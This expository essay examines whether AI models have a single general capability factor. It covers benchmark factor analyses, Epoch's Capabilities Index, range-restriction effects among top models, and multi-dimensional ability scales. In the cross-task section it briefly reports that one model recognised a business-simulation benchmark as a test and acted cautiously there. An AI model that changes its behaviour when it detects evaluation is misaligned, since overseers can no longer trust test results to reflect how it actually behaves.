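In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, explains this. Researchers now usually look for *g* with factor analysis or the related method of principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance (the differences between people). *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites surveys in which this component accounts for 40–60% of the variance. Different sets of tests also give nearly the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95.

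Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests would also correlate if each drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests, so the correlations don't prove that the brain has one general ability.

The same methods work on AI models, with benchmarks as the tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor, although fitting the data well required a second, weaker one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor, as did Krakauer.

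| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The first study conflicts with the others less than it seems to. Its comprehension factor correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so all three could partly reflect a general factor.

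The 90% needs more caution. If every pair of $K$ tests correlates at $r$, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}.$$

Even five unrelated tests would therefore give 20%. A larger problem is that Krakauer's models span several years, and later models are better at nearly everything. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The average correlation between tests was then 0.71. The formula gives 77% for that correlation, which matches the share he found. So a model that scores well for its date on one test tends to do so on the others.

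Krakauer also argues that the general factor is breaking up as models specialise. On a set of four tests, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the second group contains only four models, and he says the result can't be confirmed statistically. Four models with random scores on four tests would typically give a share of about 60%.

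His other evidence is that most correlations between the tests turn negative once he subtracts the general factor, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces most of this effect, because his five tests have nearly equal weight in the factor. What is left of each model's scores must therefore add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable numbers that add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with hard science questions, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks.

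All these results depend on which tests the researchers included. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models tests that psychologists use on patients and students. The models' overall score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. However, one of the tests, picture puzzles in which the solver completes a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a general factor found in the benchmarks developers already use may not extend to other tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly points out that psychologists took decades to assemble a broad enough set of tests for people.

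### Joining many tests into one scale

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation for a pair of benchmarks is 0.73, or 0.68 when the two come from different categories. Epoch uses this agreement to justify the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into one number.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

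$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the same curve as in the Elo formula, with benchmarks in place of opponents.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. If several models score 90% on an old benchmark and 30% on a new one, the new one must be harder, and Epoch can still place a later model that takes only the new one on the scale. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% interval for every other model.

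Forecasters want a series that outlasts any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, uses it to project capabilities forward, estimate how quickly algorithms improve, and look for sudden accelerations, which could be an early sign that AI is speeding up AI research. But Lewis compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The spacing between scores comes from the statistical model, so a bend in the curve could also come from the model and not from a change in the rate of progress.

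The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids saturation only while somebody keeps adding harder tests, although Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, calls it "saturation-proof". ARC-AGI, the original puzzle test, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. The formula predicts a score of 99.4% for a model rated 170 and 99.8% for one rated 175, a difference that a few unlucky answers would hide. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, would still separate them a little, at 88% and 91%. Epoch rates a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so a system that scored above 90% on everything would have no rating.

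Faulty answer keys distort capability estimates before that point. If 5% of the answers in the key to a test like ARC-AGI were wrong, a perfect system would score 95%, which the formula converts to a capability of about 159. The fit would treat the missing 5% as a limit of the system. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a study from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, suggests giving each benchmark its own maximum score to avoid this.

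### Why agreement shrinks at the top

A high correlation over a wide field can coexist with near-chaos among the leaders. The usual correction for range restriction is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation over the whole field, $u$ is the spread of the selected group as a fraction of the whole field's spread, and $r'$ is the correlation to expect within the group. SepaRank's correlation with ordinary benchmarks was 0.94, across models from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5. Among models that span a fifth of that range, it would be

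$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1 - 0.884 + 0.035}} \approx 0.48.$$

The models differ less than before and the measures are just as noisy, so noise makes up a larger share of the differences in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, two measures with a correlation of 0.94 put a random pair of models in the same order 89% of the time. At a correlation of 0.48, they agree on 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For benchmarks from different categories, Epoch's correlation falls from 0.68 to 0.18, at which two benchmarks would agree on 56% of pairs.

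The formula assumes equal scatter at every level of ability. Erratic answers from weak models would make the true agreement among the strongest models better than the formula estimates, and saturation would make it worse. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that benchmarks covering many years of models show higher correlations, and gives METR's time horizons and FrontierMath as examples.

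### The same models on different tasks

GPT-6 Astra has results on a game, a territorial contest, a simulated business and a mathematics test. The table compares it with four other models from 2026. A dash means the model is not in that comparison.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | StarCraft II, wins against Elite | Vending-Bench 2, alone | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | To September 2026 | 2026 | Autumn 2026 | June to September 2026 |
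| Harness | ARC Prize's Standard | Huang and Xiao's | Andon Labs' | Epoch AI's |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 92% | $15,515 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | $11,182 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 59% | – | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0% | – | – |

Astra comes first in every column. If the rankings on the four tasks were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 2%. But Astra is also the newest of the five models, so the time trend may explain this too. No two of the other models appear together in more than one column, so the table can't show whether the tasks rank them in the same order.

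Some of Astra's leads are also less secure than they look. On FrontierMath, it leads Fable 5 by about four problems, or 1.7 standard errors. Its 32-point lead over Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 is more secure, because with 55 private games the standard error of the difference is at most about 10 points. On Vending-Bench, its lead over Opus 5 is 1.8 standard errors if the leaderboard's spreads are standard errors, and about 4.5 if they are standard deviations over six runs. In StarCraft II, Astra's lead over Fable 5 is clearest against the cheating opponent, which Astra's programs often beat and Fable 5's never did.

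In other cases the rankings differ. Claude Fable 5.2, which led a general index in November, finished $6,856 behind Gemini 4 Carbon on Vending-Bench. Even if both balances were as uncertain as Opus 5's, the gap would be more than twice its standard error. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and acted cautiously in it, which explains part of the gap.

On Epoch AI's indices, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but not in software engineering, which fits a pattern in older data. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from Epoch AI, reports a second, only borderline significant component after general capability, which it summarises as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A component this small may affect the order of two models released in the same month, though it matters little for models released years apart.

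### Strange intelligence

A single scale works less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC's puzzles and little better than guessing on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No index with one number per test-taker can reproduce both results. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore rates each test-taker separately on fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and performance on older question-answering tests. These four ratings were much better than a single number at predicting scores that had been left out of the fitting.

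In data up to August 2026, the best models ranked above every human group, including committees of experts, on the scientific axis. On fluid intelligence, every human group except average people ranked above the best models. Scores were available for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) say they think such patterns will persist. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormous numbers of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each type counts. Any overall score therefore depends on the list and weights chosen, and an equally sensible list would give a very different score. So general intelligence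 comes in degrees along many dimensions, and systems can't be ranked by it in a single order.

Some writers call AI "strange" because its strengths and weaknesses are so unlike ours. A mistake that no person would make, such as taking a strawberry for a poodle, shows that a system has a blind spot but not that it is unintelligent overall, just as optical illusions don't show that people are unintelligent. Similarly, we can infer little about the rest of KataGo's play from its loss of ring-shaped groups of stones. High scores call for the same caution, since IQ tests predict other abilities in humans but may not do so in machines.

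Genewein and colleagues, writing in the Legg-Hutter tradition, reject the claim that there is no single order. They accept that a system's profile may be jagged, far above people on some tasks and below them on others, but argue that systems can still be ranked by their average over all tasks. They also point out that a specialised system may beat AIXI on a narrow set of benchmarks, but that AIXI must eventually win as the set gets broader, provided it has had the same training data.

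An average does rank systems, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the weights. Suppose system A scores 90% on one type of task and 30% on a second, while B scores 50% and 60%. A has the higher average only if the first type gets more than about 43% of the weight. The Legg-Hutter weights depend on a choice of programming language, which gives little reason to prefer A. Genewein and colleagues would allow a narrower set of tasks, such as all those of present or future human interest. That is sensible for practical purposes, but the measure can then no longer be called independent of humans.

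The choice of weights doesn't matter if one system is better at everything. A system C that scores 95% and 70% beats both A and B under any weights. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the general factor is relevant to it. A system that is far ahead will rank higher under most reasonable weights. Between close rivals, one system rarely leads on everything. If the better system has a 90% chance of leading on each of 20 types of task, independently, it has only a 12% chance of leading on all of them.

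### Extending human scales upward

One alternative is to drop the overall ranking and measure each ability on its own scale. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for rating a question's demands, such as how much logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding of other minds it requires. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on a scale from 0 (no demand) to "5+". The researchers then tested 15 language models and estimated each one's abilities from how its success rate fell as the demands rose.

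Unlike an Elo rating or the ECI, these estimates don't depend on which other models took the test. They also help predict failures. A system at level 2 in some ability will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however good it is at everything else. In a weighted average, its other strengths would make up for the weakness.

Zhou and colleagues describe the scales as open-ended, so in principle they never saturate. But their rubrics put everything from level 5 upwards in one category. To distinguish higher levels, somebody has to describe levels 6 and 7 and find example questions for each. The rater also has to recognise those demands in questions it may be unable to answer.

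*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* ties the same 18 scales to the world's population, so that each level is $B$ times rarer than the one below. The scales then share a unit, and level 4 is as rare in reasoning as in knowledge. In a first calibration, current AI systems ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

The researchers start from results on school tests such as PISA and on public reasoning tests, but the test-takers are not a representative sample of humanity. They therefore describe the test-takers to a language model, give it the group's success rate on a question, and ask it to estimate the rate for the whole world. The best versions of this method made only small errors when tested on groups with known results. Such checks become impossible for very hard questions. If 5,000 people attempt a level-5 question and $B$ is 10, the expected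 number of correct answers is 0.05.

Rarity among people may also be the wrong unit for machines. Almost nobody can multiply two 50-digit numbers in their head, which would put the task at a very high level, yet a cheap computer does it instantly. The researchers answer that human and AI errors tend to rise together, given a good measure of difficulty, and cite experiments with sums and anagrams, but those are tasks that people can do. Questions that nobody alive can answer are all beyond the top of the scale, so the scale can't distinguish a conjecture that would take mathematicians another year to settle from one that would take them a thousand.
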